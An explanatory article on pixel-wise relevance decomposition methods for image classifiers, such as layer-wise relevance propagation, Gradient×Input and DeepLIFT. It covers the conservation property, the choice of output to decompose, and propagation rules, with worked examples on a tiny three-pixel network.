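# Pixel-wise relevance decomposition: explanation scores that add up to a network's output

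## What does it mean for pixel scores to add up to a network's output?

Pixel-wise relevance decomposition is a way to explain an image classifier's output for one particular image. An image classifier is a program that takes in an image and returns a label such as "cat" or "airplane". Most current ones are neural networks with millions of internal weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about why the network produced a given label by reading those weights. A decomposition method divides the network's output among the pixels, giving each one a signed number called its relevance score. Displayed as colours at their pixel positions, the scores form a heatmap. Many techniques produce heatmaps, but decomposition methods also require the scores to sum to the output.

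### The requirement and its variants

A greyscale image with d pixels can be written as a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), and a classifier is a function f that turns this list into a real number. A neural network computes f in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer below, usually adds a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The most common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final step called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. To explain the label "cat", one typically takes f to be the cat logit.

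Write R_p(x) for the relevance score of pixel p in image x. The requirement is then

f(x) = Σ_p R_p(x) for every image x.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, call a heatmapping method "conservative" if it meets this condition, which is called conservation. The condition must hold for every image, so a method whose scores add up on just one photograph does not meet it.

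*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) is the source of the property, but states it in a weaker form, with ≈ in place of the equals sign. The weaker form is deliberate. One of the paper's two approaches approximates f by a straight-line (first-order Taylor) expansion and drops the remainder. In the other, the constants inside the neurons can absorb part of the total, which needs separate treatment.

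Bach and colleagues also require that positive scores mark evidence that the object is present and negative scores mark evidence against it. This only makes sense if zero has a meaning for the total too, so they assume a classifier with its threshold at zero, where f(x) > 0 means "present" and f(x) < 0 means "absent". An input where f equals zero, called a root point, is one on which the classifier is maximally undecided. The scores then divide up the difference between the image's output and this undecided value of zero. Montavon and colleagues work with a narrower case in which f is never negative and zero means that the object is absent. In that case, one can also require that no pixel score be negative. An image with f(x) = 0 must then get a score of zero at every pixel, because non-negative numbers that sum to zero are all zero.

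A colour photograph has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and a decomposition gives each value its own score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, add the three scores to get one score for the pixel, which leaves the overall total unchanged. Scores can be added across whole regions of an image in the same way.

A second version of the requirement compares the image with a reference input, the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it under the name completeness:

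Σ_p R_p(x) = f(x) − f(baseline).

They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause, and that an explanation of a network needs an input to represent that absence. For object recognition, they suggest a black image as this baseline. If a network outputs 4 on a photograph and 1 on the black image, complete scores sum to 3. When the baseline output is close to zero, as they report for black images, subtracting it hardly matters, and one can read the scores as shares of the output itself. According to a recent survey, Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most additive methods divide up the difference between the two outputs.

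Sundararajan and colleagues see completeness as a sanity check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive, and find it clearly desirable when the output is used as a number. They give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data, where a customer could want to know how many dollars each entry accounts for. An exact total may be less useful when a classifier is used only for its top label, since a cat logit of 4 has no unit like dollars.

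### Which output?

What the pixel scores must add up to depends on which of several quantities we call the output. Bach and colleagues allow probabilities if we first subtract 0.5, so that zero still marks indecision. But in their own experiments on handwritten digits, they decompose the last layer's raw scores and ignore the softmax. Sarpong and Commey also take f to be the logit whenever there are more than two classes.

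The trouble with logits is that their absolute size has no effect on the classification. The softmax computes the probability of class c as

y_c = e^(z_c) / Σ_i e^(z_i),

where z_i is the logit of class i. Add the same number t to every logit, and every exponential in the formula gains the factor e^t, above and below the line, so it cancels. Suppose a network has only two classes, cat and dog, with logits 4 and 1, and then somebody adds 6 to both.

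| Quantity to divide among the pixels | Logits 4 and 1 | Logits 10 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 4 | 10 |
| Cat probability | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Cat probability minus 0.5 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 3 | 3 |

The two networks make the same classifications with the same confidence, but the scores in a conservative heatmap of the cat logit must sum to 4 for one and 10 for the other. If the shift were −4, the scores would have to sum to zero for an image to which the network assigns a 95% probability of being a cat.

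The added term t can also depend on the image, as long as it is the same for all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude from this that individual logits are "meaningless on their own", because adding a suitable function of the image to all of them can give a logit's gradient any structure without changing any prediction.

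Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, did this with VGG19, a standard image network. They added 10 times the sum of the activations at the top left position of the network's last pooling layer to every logit. Then they ran Grad-CAM, which builds coarse heatmaps from the gradients of a chosen score. The logit heatmaps now highlighted the upper left corner for both the soccer ball and maze classes, while the probability heatmaps did not change. Grad-CAM does not satisfy conservation, and Lerma and Lucas suggest, but do not test, that methods that do satisfy it have the same problem. Even without a test, we know that if scores sum to the logit, their total must change by the same amount as the logit.

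It is less clear how much this matters for a network that nobody has tampered with. Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that logit gradients in ordinary networks look so orderly when nothing in the classification task forces them to. They conjecture that training happens to make the logits track how likely an image is under each class.

Why not divide the probability, then? Mostly because it flattens out. For two classes, *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) gives the relation

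∇y₁ = y₁(1 − y₁)(∇z₁ − ∇z₂),

where ∇ stands for the list of partial derivatives with respect to the pixels. At a probability of 0.5 the factor in front is 0.25; at 0.99 it is about 0.01. A method that builds its scores from these derivatives produces a nearly empty map exactly where the network is most confident, and a nearly empty map cannot account for a probability close to 1. The paper therefore advises using logits. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a language model's predictions to its internal components, stops at the logits partly for the same reason and admits a cost: the method structurally misses components whose job is to suppress an answer.

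*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) offers a compromise. It starts from the derivatives of the target's probability with respect to all the logits, so evidence for other classes counts against the target. In the cat and dog example, the starting amounts are about +0.045 for cat and −0.045 for dog. These cancel, so a heatmap that conserves them sums to zero rather than to the cat score.

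The difference between two logits seems better to decompose. It stays the same when both logits shift by the same amount. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it does not flatten out as the network grows confident. With two classes, it is zero exactly when both probabilities are 0.5, as the sign convention of Bach and colleagues requires. With a thousand classes, one has to decide what to subtract, and "why cat and not dog?" can have a different answer from "why cat and not airplane?". *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced a decomposition method called DeepLIFT, compares each class with the average class by subtracting from each of the last layer's weights the mean of the corresponding weights over all classes. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives a contribution of zero to any neuron that raises every class's logit equally.

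In practice, people often don't state whether a heatmap explains a logit or a probability, which leaves readers unable to interpret its total. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) says that explanation methods don't clearly distinguish between the two. It finds that methods in the Grad-CAM family did better on probabilities, while methods that accumulate gradients along a path did better on logits.

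### A network with three pixels

A very small network makes the problem concrete. It has three pixels, two hidden neurons and one output, which plays the part of a logit:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)
f = 2h₁ − h₂

For the image x = (1, 2, 1), the first neuron computes 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and the second computes −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. Both values are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the output is 2·3 − 2 = 4. None of the neurons has a constant term, so a black image (0, 0, 0) gives an output of zero. Conservation and completeness with a black baseline therefore both require the pixel scores to add up to 4.

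Conservation alone barely narrows down how to divide the 4 among the three pixels. An equal split of 4/3 each satisfies it, as does giving everything to the first pixel, or assigning scores of 100, −100 and 4. Montavon and colleagues use the first two as examples of maps that satisfy conservation but explain nothing. A sensible division has to follow the way the network computed the 4.

For a linear function, one that is just a weighted sum of the pixels, there is an obvious way to do that. If f(x) = Σ w_p·x_p, the output already comes as a sum with one term per pixel, and one can set R_p = w_p·x_p. As *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) puts the intuition, a feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is actually there, and the product needs both. Strip the ReLUs out of the small network and it becomes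 linear:

f = 2(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) − (−x₁ + x₂ + x₃) = 5x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃.

For the image (1, 2, 1) the scores are 5, 2 and −3, which sum to 4. Pixel 1 contributes most to the positive output, even though pixel 2 is twice as bright, while pixel 3 counts against a positive output. For display, Bach and colleagues divide all scores by the largest absolute value, which here gives 1, 0.4 and −0.6. These scaled scores sum to 0.8, so the heatmap's colours show the scores' proportions but not their original total.

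Restoring the ReLUs complicates the linear answer. When pixel 1 is shown alone, with the other two black, h₁ is 2 and the ReLU changes h₂ from −1 to 0. The network outputs 4, while the linear formula predicts 5. The difference arises because pixel 1 raises the output by lowering h₂, which it can do only when pixels 2 and 3 have made h₂ positive. Pixel 2 alone gives an output of 2, and pixel 3 alone gives −1. The three outputs sum to 5, one more than the output for the full image, and it is not obvious which pixel's score should be reduced to remove the excess.

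### From additive classifiers to networks

The linear recipe existed for additive classifiers by 2006, before it was used on neural networks. An additive classifier's score is a sum of functions of one feature each, plus a constant, and each feature's contribution is its term in the sum. In *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013) extended this rule to find how much each input contributed to a classifier's score through several layers of processing. Their networks alternated between layers that match patterns and layers that take a maximum, with a linear classifier on top. They scored the top features by the additive rule and then worked downwards, splitting each node's contribution among its inputs in fractions that sum to 1. Where a node takes a maximum, its whole contribution goes to the largest input. They also left the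 constant out of the classifier, so the top features' contributions added up to the full score. On test images containing an "L" and a mirrored "L", the method scored the pixels around the "L" as evidence for the class "L" and those around the mirrored "L" as evidence against it.

Bach and colleagues generalised the downward pass two years later and named it layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. They applied it to two kinds of classifier then in wide use, bag-of-words models and neural networks. A bag-of-words model describes an image by how strongly its small patches match a vocabulary of typical patches. LRP passes this model's score first to the vocabulary entries, then to the patches, and then in equal parts to the pixels that each patch covers. In a neural network, LRP passes the score from neuron to neuron, and the total must stay the same from each layer to the next. Bach and colleagues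 present LRP as a set of constraints and don't fix the formula for splitting a neuron's relevance, so formulas that produce different heatmaps can all qualify.

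## How can the output be passed back to the pixels without loss?

In layer-wise relevance propagation, the output neuron starts with a relevance of f(x) and divides it among the neurons that feed it. They divide what they get among their own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. Bach and colleagues call the portion that neuron k hands to its input i a message, which we can write as R_(i←k). The messages have to meet two conditions:

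Σ_i R_(i←k) = R_k

R_i = Σ_k R_(i←k)

The upper line requires the messages from a neuron k to all its inputs to add up to the relevance of k. The lower line defines the relevance of a neuron or pixel i as the sum of the messages it receives from all the neurons it feeds.

Together they guarantee that the total survives the step from one layer to the next:

Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_k R_(i←k) = Σ_k Σ_i R_(i←k) = Σ_k R_k

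The first step substitutes the definition of R_i. The second reorders the sum of messages, which doesn't change its value because the sum is finite. The last uses the condition that each neuron k passes on all its relevance. Repeating the argument from the top layer to the bottom gives conservation, f(x) = Σ_p R_p.

These conditions are stricter than they need to be to keep the layer totals equal. The totals would also stay equal if one neuron passed on too little relevance and another passed on too much by the same amount. But with the strict conditions, we can check each neuron on its own.

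Montavon and colleagues compare the procedure to an electrical circuit. As much current flows out of each junction as flows in, so the currents at the far ends add up to the current injected at the start. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, prove that relevance is conserved in the same way in networks where some connections skip layers, as in many modern image classifiers.

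How a current splits at a junction depends on the resistance of each branch, not just on the law that current in equals current out. LRP likewise needs a rule for splitting relevance, because the message conditions alone allow any three pixel scores that sum to 4 in the small network. For example, the scores 100, −100 and 4 from the previous section meet the conditions if the output sends its whole 4 to h₁ and h₁ sends those three amounts to the pixels.

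### Three rules for splitting relevance

The usual way to split a neuron's relevance among its inputs is based on what each input contributed to the neuron's value. Let a_i be the value of input i (for a pixel, this is x_i) and w_ik the weight on its connection to neuron k. Then input i contributes a_i·w_ik to the weighted sum in k. For the image (1, 2, 1), the three pixels contribute 2, 2 and −1 to h₁ and −1, 2 and 1 to h₂. In turn, h₁ contributes 6 to the output and h₂ contributes −2.

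**LRP-0** gives each input a share proportional to its signed contribution:

R_(i←k) = (a_i·w_ik / Σ_j a_j·w_jk) · R_k

The fractions sum to 1, so the neuron passes on all its relevance. If an input's contribution has the opposite sign to the neuron's total, the input gets relevance of the opposite sign to the neuron's. In the small network, h₁ gets 6/4 of the output's 4, which is 6, and h₂ gets −2/4 of it, which is −2. h₁ divides its 6 in the proportions 2 : 2 : −1, sending 4, 4 and −2 to the pixels, and h₂ divides its −2 in the proportions −1 : 2 : 1, sending 1, −2 and −1. The pixel scores are therefore 4 + 1 = 5, 4 − 2 = 2 and −2 − 1 = −3.

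Pixel 1 lowers h₂, and h₂ lowers the output, so the message from h₂ to pixel 1 is positive and forms part of the pixel's score.

The formula doesn't contain the ReLU. Bach and colleagues point out that the nonlinearity has an effect only indirectly, by setting the neuron's value and therefore the share that the neuron gets from the layer above. The rule can therefore also handle neurons whose activation function has no derivative.

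**The z+ rule** leaves out negative contributions altogether. Writing w⁺ for a weight with negative values replaced by zero, it is

R_(i←k) = (a_i·w⁺_ik / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk) · R_k

for inputs that are never negative, such as the values that come out of a ReLU. In the small network h₁ is the only neuron with a positive contribution to the output, so it gets all 4. It passes 2 each to pixels 1 and 2, and pixel 3 gets nothing. The scores are (2, 2, 0). They contain no trace of h₂, although h₂ lowered the output by 2, and no sign that pixel 3 counted against the class. When the output is positive, this rule cannot produce a negative score.

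*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts these methods as games between two players, notes that the rule is the same as Excitation Backprop. Deep Taylor decomposition also derives the rule, using Taylor expansions at each neuron.

**The αβ rule** keeps the negative contributions but handles them separately:

R_(i←k) = (α · a_i·w⁺_ik / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk − β · a_i·w⁻_ik / Σ_j a_j·w⁻_jk) · R_k

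Here w⁻ is the weight with positive values set to zero, α − β = 1, and β is at least 0. The positive contributors share α times the neuron's relevance and the negative ones share −β times it, so the two amounts add up to the neuron's relevance. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule.

With α = 2 and β = 1, the output sends 8 to h₁ and −4 to h₂. h₁ divides its 8 into 8 for pixel 1, 8 for pixel 2 and −8 for pixel 3. h₂ divides its −4 into 4, −16/3 and −8/3 for the same pixels. Adding these for each pixel gives scores of 12, 8/3 and −32/3.

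| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −2 | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 10 |
| z+ | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| αβ (α = 2, β = 1) | 8 | −4 | 12 | 8/3 | −32/3 | 4 | 25⅓ |

A score of 12 is hard to read as a "share" of an output of 4. Conservation fixes only the sum of the scores, so individual scores can be any size if the positive and negative ones cancel. Under the αβ rule, the sizes tend to grow with depth, because a neuron with both positive and negative contributions passes on messages whose absolute values add up to α + β times its own relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the factor is 3 per layer. In the small network, the absolute total grows from 4 to 12 to 36, then falls to 25⅓ only because two messages of opposite sign are added at pixel 2.

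This growth may be why α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for Montavon and colleagues on the fairly shallow CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 were more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

### Two traps in the αβ rule

Bach and colleagues write the αβ rule with a plus sign in front of β and require α + β = 1, while most later papers use a minus sign and require α − β = 1. The two βs have opposite signs, so α = 2, β = 1 in the later convention is α = 2, β = −1 in theirs. Their example is α = β = 1/2, which the later convention rules out because its β would be negative. On the small network, this choice gives scores of 3/2, 7/6 and 4/3. These sum to 4, but every input that inhibited a neuron now gets credit for supporting it, and pixel 3 scores higher than pixel 2. Gibaru and Nyiri still use the older convention, as does their earlier paper, *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025).

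*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) shows that when the parameters break the constraint, each layer multiplies the total by the same constant for every neuron. With α = 2 and β = 1/2 in the later notation, the constant is 1.5, and the scores in the small network would sum to 9 instead of 4. Dividing by 1.5 twice would correct this.

Another problem is that the rule assumes every neuron has contributions of both signs. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the literature leaves this assumption implicit. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the β term becomes zero divided by zero. Implementations drop the term, so the neuron passes on α times the relevance it received.

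This happens in the small network if we turn pixel 3 black. For the image (1, 2, 0), h₁ is 4, h₂ is 1 and the output is 7. The output sends a relevance of 14 to h₁. Because h₁ has only positive contributions, 2 and 2, it sends 14 to each of the first two pixels, or 28 in all. The final scores are 21, 0 and 0, which sum to three times the output. Gibaru and Nyiri fix this by letting such a neuron divide its relevance once among the contributions it has. The scores become 14, −7 and 0, which sum to the output, 7.

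### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input

The LRP-0 scores (5, 2, −3) are the same as those of the purely linear network from the previous section, the one without ReLUs. This is no accident. In a ReLU network without constant terms, LRP-0 gives every pixel the score

R_p = x_p · ∂f/∂x_p,

the pixel's value times the partial derivative of the output with respect to it. The method that computes this product directly is Gradient×Input.

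The proof rests on the fact that the ReLU passes through zero in a straight line on each side. If we multiply its input by a positive number t, its output is multiplied by t too. Weighted sums without constants behave in the same way, and so does a whole network built from the two:

f(t·x) = t·f(x) for every t > 0.

Differentiating both sides with respect to t and setting t = 1 gives

Σ_p x_p · ∂f/∂x_p = f(x).

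So Gradient×Input satisfies conservation in such a network. This doesn't prove that it equals LRP-0, since many sets of scores have the same sum. To prove they are equal, we need to follow the relevance messages back from the output and show that each neuron's relevance is its value times the derivative of f with respect to that value, R_k = a_k · ∂f/∂a_k.

At the output this is true, because the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose it is true for every neuron k in some layer, and look at the messages that k sends. If k is active, the ReLU leaves its weighted sum unchanged, so the denominator in the LRP-0 formula is a_k itself. It cancels the a_k in R_k:

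R_(i←k) = (a_i·w_ik / a_k) · a_k · ∂f/∂a_k = a_i · w_ik · ∂f/∂a_k

If k is inactive, its value and its relevance are both zero. It sends nothing, and a small change in its inputs doesn't affect the output through it either. Adding up the messages to i therefore gives a_i times the sum of w_ik · ∂f/∂a_k over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is ∂f/∂a_i. The statement is then true one layer further down, and by repetition for the pixels. (It leaves aside images for which a neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, where the derivative may not exist.)

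Both hidden neurons of the small network are active at the image (1, 2, 1), so f equals the linear network near that image. Its derivatives there are 5, 1 and −3, and multiplying them by the pixel values gives 5, 2 and −3.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) was among the first papers to show this equality. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) extended it to any activation function g. It showed that LRP with signed contributions is equivalent to computing the gradient with the ratio g(z)/z in place of the slope g′(z) at each neuron, then multiplying the result by the input. For the ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, equals 0.5 at z = 0, so its ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the relevance then concentrated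 on a few pixels and the maps were no longer meaningful.

The equality matters in practice because LRP-0's fractions become huge when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, leaving a tiny total to divide by. Bach and colleagues list this as a drawback and add a small stabilising constant to the denominator, which loses some of the relevance. But if a ReLU network uses LRP-0 in every layer, a neuron with a tiny value also has a proportionally tiny relevance, and the two cancel as in the proof. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends computing the scores as Gradient×Input, which involves no division and needs no stabiliser. The huge fractions are a real danger when a different rule in the layers above has made relevance no longer proportional to value.

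LRP-0 scores also jump where the gradient does. For the image (3, 2, 1), the weighted sum in h₂ is zero and the output is 14. If pixel 3 is slightly brighter, h₂ switches on and the scores are close to (15, 2, −3); if it is slightly darker, h₂ is off and they are close to (12, 4, −2). The output hardly changes, and both sets of scores add up to it. The z+ rule gives about (10.5, 3.5, 0) in both cases.

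Gibaru and Nyiri measured the effect on VGG-16, a standard image network, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to the input. The LRP-0 map changed by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06% to 0.11%.

In the networks where the equality holds, LRP-0 is the gradient multiplied by the image, so it is no more principled than the gradient. The z+ and αβ rules differ from this product, since multiplying derivatives of 5, 1 and −3 by the pixel values of an image without black pixels cannot give scores of 2, 2 and 0.

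### Different rules at different depths

The conservation proof requires only that each neuron pass on what it received, so different neurons can use different rules. Many solutions meet this requirement, and Bach and colleagues warn that some of them are poor. Their example divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For the linear version of the small network, whose contributions are 5, 2 and −3, the scores would be 2, 0.8 and 1.2. They sum to 4, but pixel 3 appears to support the class even though its contribution is negative.

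They suggest also requiring that the larger of two positive contributions to a neuron get at least as much relevance as the smaller. This constraint would not exclude this example, and it does not determine the exact amounts. Gibaru and Nyiri show that each of the standard rules is the unique solution of an optimisation problem, but one must first choose a reference pattern of contributions. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't determine which reference to use.

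There is a similar choice for layers that take a maximum, which are common in image networks. Bach and colleagues send all the relevance to the largest input. Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide it in proportion to the inputs' values, so that the heatmap doesn't change abruptly when a different input becomes the largest. Both rules conserve the total relevance.

People now often combine several rules in one network. One common rule is the γ rule, which adds γ times the positive part of each weight to that weight and then applies LRP-0. With γ = 0 it is LRP-0, and as γ grows it approaches the z+ rule. For the small network, γ = 1 gives scores of about 2.9, 2.1 and −1.0. Another common rule is the ε rule, which is LRP-0 with the stabilising constant.

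*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* describes using the γ rule in the lower layers and either γ or ε in the higher ones. The reasoning is that noise does more harm in the lower layers because they are closest to the map people will look at. Montavon and colleagues recommend a separate rule for the first layer, where the inputs are pixels. This rule measures each pixel's contribution relative to the value least favourable to the neuron, which is the darkest possible value if the weight is positive and the brightest if it is negative. A black pixel can therefore get a nonzero score, which is impossible under the three rules above.

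Some methods also vary the rule or its settings by type of layer. In *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain a classifier of handwritten digits that does part of its computation in curved space. They use the γ rule with γ = 0.25 for its linear layers and their own rule for the steps that map values into and out of that space. *Playing the Network Backward* tested an LRP variant on a vision transformer, a network that handles an image as a sequence of patches. The variant uses one γ for convolutions, another for ordinary linear layers and a separate ε for attention, with the values chosen by grid search on validation images. Gibaru and Nyiri let α and β differ even between neurons, so that a more active neuron sends more of its relevance to the inputs that excited it.

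The benefit of mixing rules is uncertain. Sarpong and Commey state in their survey that combining rules gives maps that are empirically more faithful to the model than those of any single rule. Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, object that the usual advice on which rule to use at which depth of VGG-16 rests on theoretical reasoning and lacks rigorous validation. They used an evolutionary search to tune LRP's parameters, and the version that also mixed rule types did not consistently beat the one that kept a single rule and varied its parameters by layer. They found the mixed version hard to tune because it had so many combinations to search, so its performance may reflect the difficulty of the search more than the value of mixing.

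## Why might dividing the output explain more than a gradient map?

The main alternative to a decomposition is the sensitivity map, which scores each pixel by the absolute value or the square of the output's partial derivative with respect to that pixel. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, and scientists have regularly used sensitivity maps in fields such as medical diagnosis and ecological modelling. Supporters of decomposition make several arguments against these maps, though there are reasonable replies to most of them.

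### The output and its slope

Montavon and colleagues start from what the squared derivatives add up to:

Σ_p (∂f/∂x_p)² = ‖∇f‖²

The right-hand side is the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes around the image. In the small network, the derivatives at (1, 2, 1) are 5, 1 and −3. Their squares sum to 35, while the output is 4. Other images show how little the two numbers have to do with each other:

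| Image | Output | Squared derivatives | LRP-0 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 4 | 25, 1, 9 | 5, 2, −3 |
| (2, 4, 2) | 8 | 25, 1, 9 | 10, 4, −6 |
| (0, 3, 1) | 0 | 25, 1, 9 | 0, 3, −3 |

Both hidden neurons are active for all three images, so the derivatives stay the same and the sensitivity map is identical whether the output is 8 or 0. For a network that detects cars, Montavon and colleagues say that such a map shows "what makes this image more/less a car", while a decomposition shows what makes it a car.

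One can also get the squared derivatives by expanding f around a point a tiny step δ away from the image, in the direction in which the output falls fastest. Each pixel then gets a score of δ times its squared derivative. With δ = 0.01, the scores in the small network are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.09, which add up to 0.35 out of a total output of 4. The remaining 3.65 is the output at the nearby point, and the expansion doesn't divide it among the pixels.

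A defender of gradient maps could reply that it is reasonable to ask how the output changes with each pixel. If someone wants to know what happens when pixel 3 gets slightly brighter, the derivative of −3 is the right answer. Squaring the derivative hides its sign, but a map of the unsquared derivatives keeps it.

### Whether the feature is there

In the image (0, 3, 1), pixel 1 is black, but it has the highest score in the sensitivity map because the output is most sensitive to changes in its value. Gradient×Input multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value, so it gives pixel 1 a score of zero. This example is a weak argument for relevance propagation itself, because LRP-0 gives the same scores as Gradient×Input in a ReLU network without constants.

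The multiplication also gives every black pixel (value 0) a score of zero, even when its darkness affects the output. For the image (1, 2, 0), the output is 7 and the LRP-0 scores are 5, 2 and 0. If pixel 3 had a brightness of 1, the output would be only 4, so its darkness is part of the reason the output is high. Similarly, a real classifier may use the dark centre of a handwritten 0 to distinguish it from an 8.

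Whether a black pixel gets a score can depend on how the programmer stores the image. If black is stored as 0, multiplying a derivative by a black pixel's value gives zero. Montavon and colleagues represent black as −0.5 and white as 1.5 in their digit experiments, so the product is no longer automatically zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that Gradient×Input implicitly compares the image with an input of all zeros.

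Montavon and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate rule for the first layer, called the zᴮ rule. If brightness in the small network runs from 0 to 3, using the z+ rule at the output and the zᴮ rule below it gives scores of 2, 2 and 3 for (1, 2, 0), so the black pixel gets the largest share.

### Saturation

A derivative can be zero even though the feature matters a great deal. Consider a network with one pixel:

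f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the output is 1 and its derivative is 0. The sensitivity map therefore gives the pixel a score of 0, although this pixel alone raised the output from 0 to 1. This breaks a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity, which says that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Completeness with a black baseline is stricter here, because it requires the only pixel's score to equal the whole change in output, which is 1.

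LRP-0 also fails this test. Gradient×Input gives 2 · 0 = 0. If we follow the relevance down from the output, the constant receives all of it, because the constant contributes 1 to the output and the hidden neuron contributes 0. The earlier proof that LRP-0 conserves the total doesn't apply here because it assumed a network without constants, and this network has two.

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT with this problem in mind. It replaces each neuron's slope with the change in the neuron's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. As x goes from 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore −1/−2 = 1/2, whereas the slope at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying the ratio by the weights on either side, both −1, and by the pixel's change of 2 gives a score of 1.

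They use a similar example to show that multiplying the gradient by the input is not enough. A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0.1 at x = 10.1. Gradient×Input assigns 10.1 to the pixel and −10 to the constant there, but assigns zero to both at x = 9.9. At x = 10.1, DeepLIFT assigns the pixel 0.1, which equals the output.

Saturation also occurs in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled the brightness of photographs from zero up to the original and recorded the scores of Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the score for the class had levelled off by 20% of full brightness. The logit of the top class levelled off too, so the softmax's squashing of large values can't fully explain this. The paper hypothesizes that important features have useful gradients early in training and lose them once the network has learned the features well.

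Still, the zero gradient at x = 2 is correct for small changes, because making the pixel slightly darker or brighter leaves the output at 1. A score of 1 could mislead someone who reads it as a prediction of how the output would respond to a change in the pixel. The risk is clearer with two pixels and the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), when both pixels equal 1. DeepLIFT gives each pixel a score of 1/2, but blacking out either one alone doesn't change the output.

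### Maps without a total

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also send a signal back from the output to the pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues describe how they differ from the gradient in how they handle ReLUs. The gradient stops at a neuron that was inactive when the network processed the image. Deconvolution stops any negative signal, whether or not the neuron was active. Guided backpropagation stops the signal if it is negative or if the neuron was inactive.

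In the small network, the output sends a signal of 2 to h₁ and −1 to h₂. For the image (1, 2, 1), both methods discard the −1 and pass 4, 2 and −2 to the pixels. These happen to sum to 4, the output, but this is a coincidence. For the image (2, 4, 2) the values are the same and the output is 8. For the image (0, 1, 2), where h₁ is inactive and the output is −3, guided backpropagation gives zero everywhere and deconvolution still gives 4, 2 and −2. (In networks with max-pooling layers, deconvolution depends on the image somewhat more, because it sends the signal back to the positions of the maxima.)

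Both methods also give zero in the saturation example, because the signal that reaches the ReLU is −1. Sundararajan and colleagues also find that both violate Sensitivity, but they attribute this to the methods passing signals only through active ReLUs. That explanation doesn't match how Shrikumar and colleagues describe deconvolution.

The larger complaint about gradient maps is that a value of 4 in one has no clear meaning. Montavon and colleagues observe that deconvolution doesn't aim to give pixel values a defined meaning beyond forming a pattern people can interpret. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes each score in a complete decomposition as a portion of the change in output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) similarly says that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign" of the scores.

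This argument seems right about units. It matters less to someone who only wants to see which pattern excites a neuron, which was the purpose of deconvolution. A method can also leave things out even when its scores add up to the output. The z+ rule discards h₂, just as guided backpropagation does, and its scores of 2, 2 and 0 still sum to 4.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the choice among LRP's rules was at first mainly heuristic. They developed deep Taylor decomposition to derive the rules from a mathematical principle. They want its heatmaps to be *consistent*, meaning both conservative and *positive*, with no score below zero. Positivity assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class.

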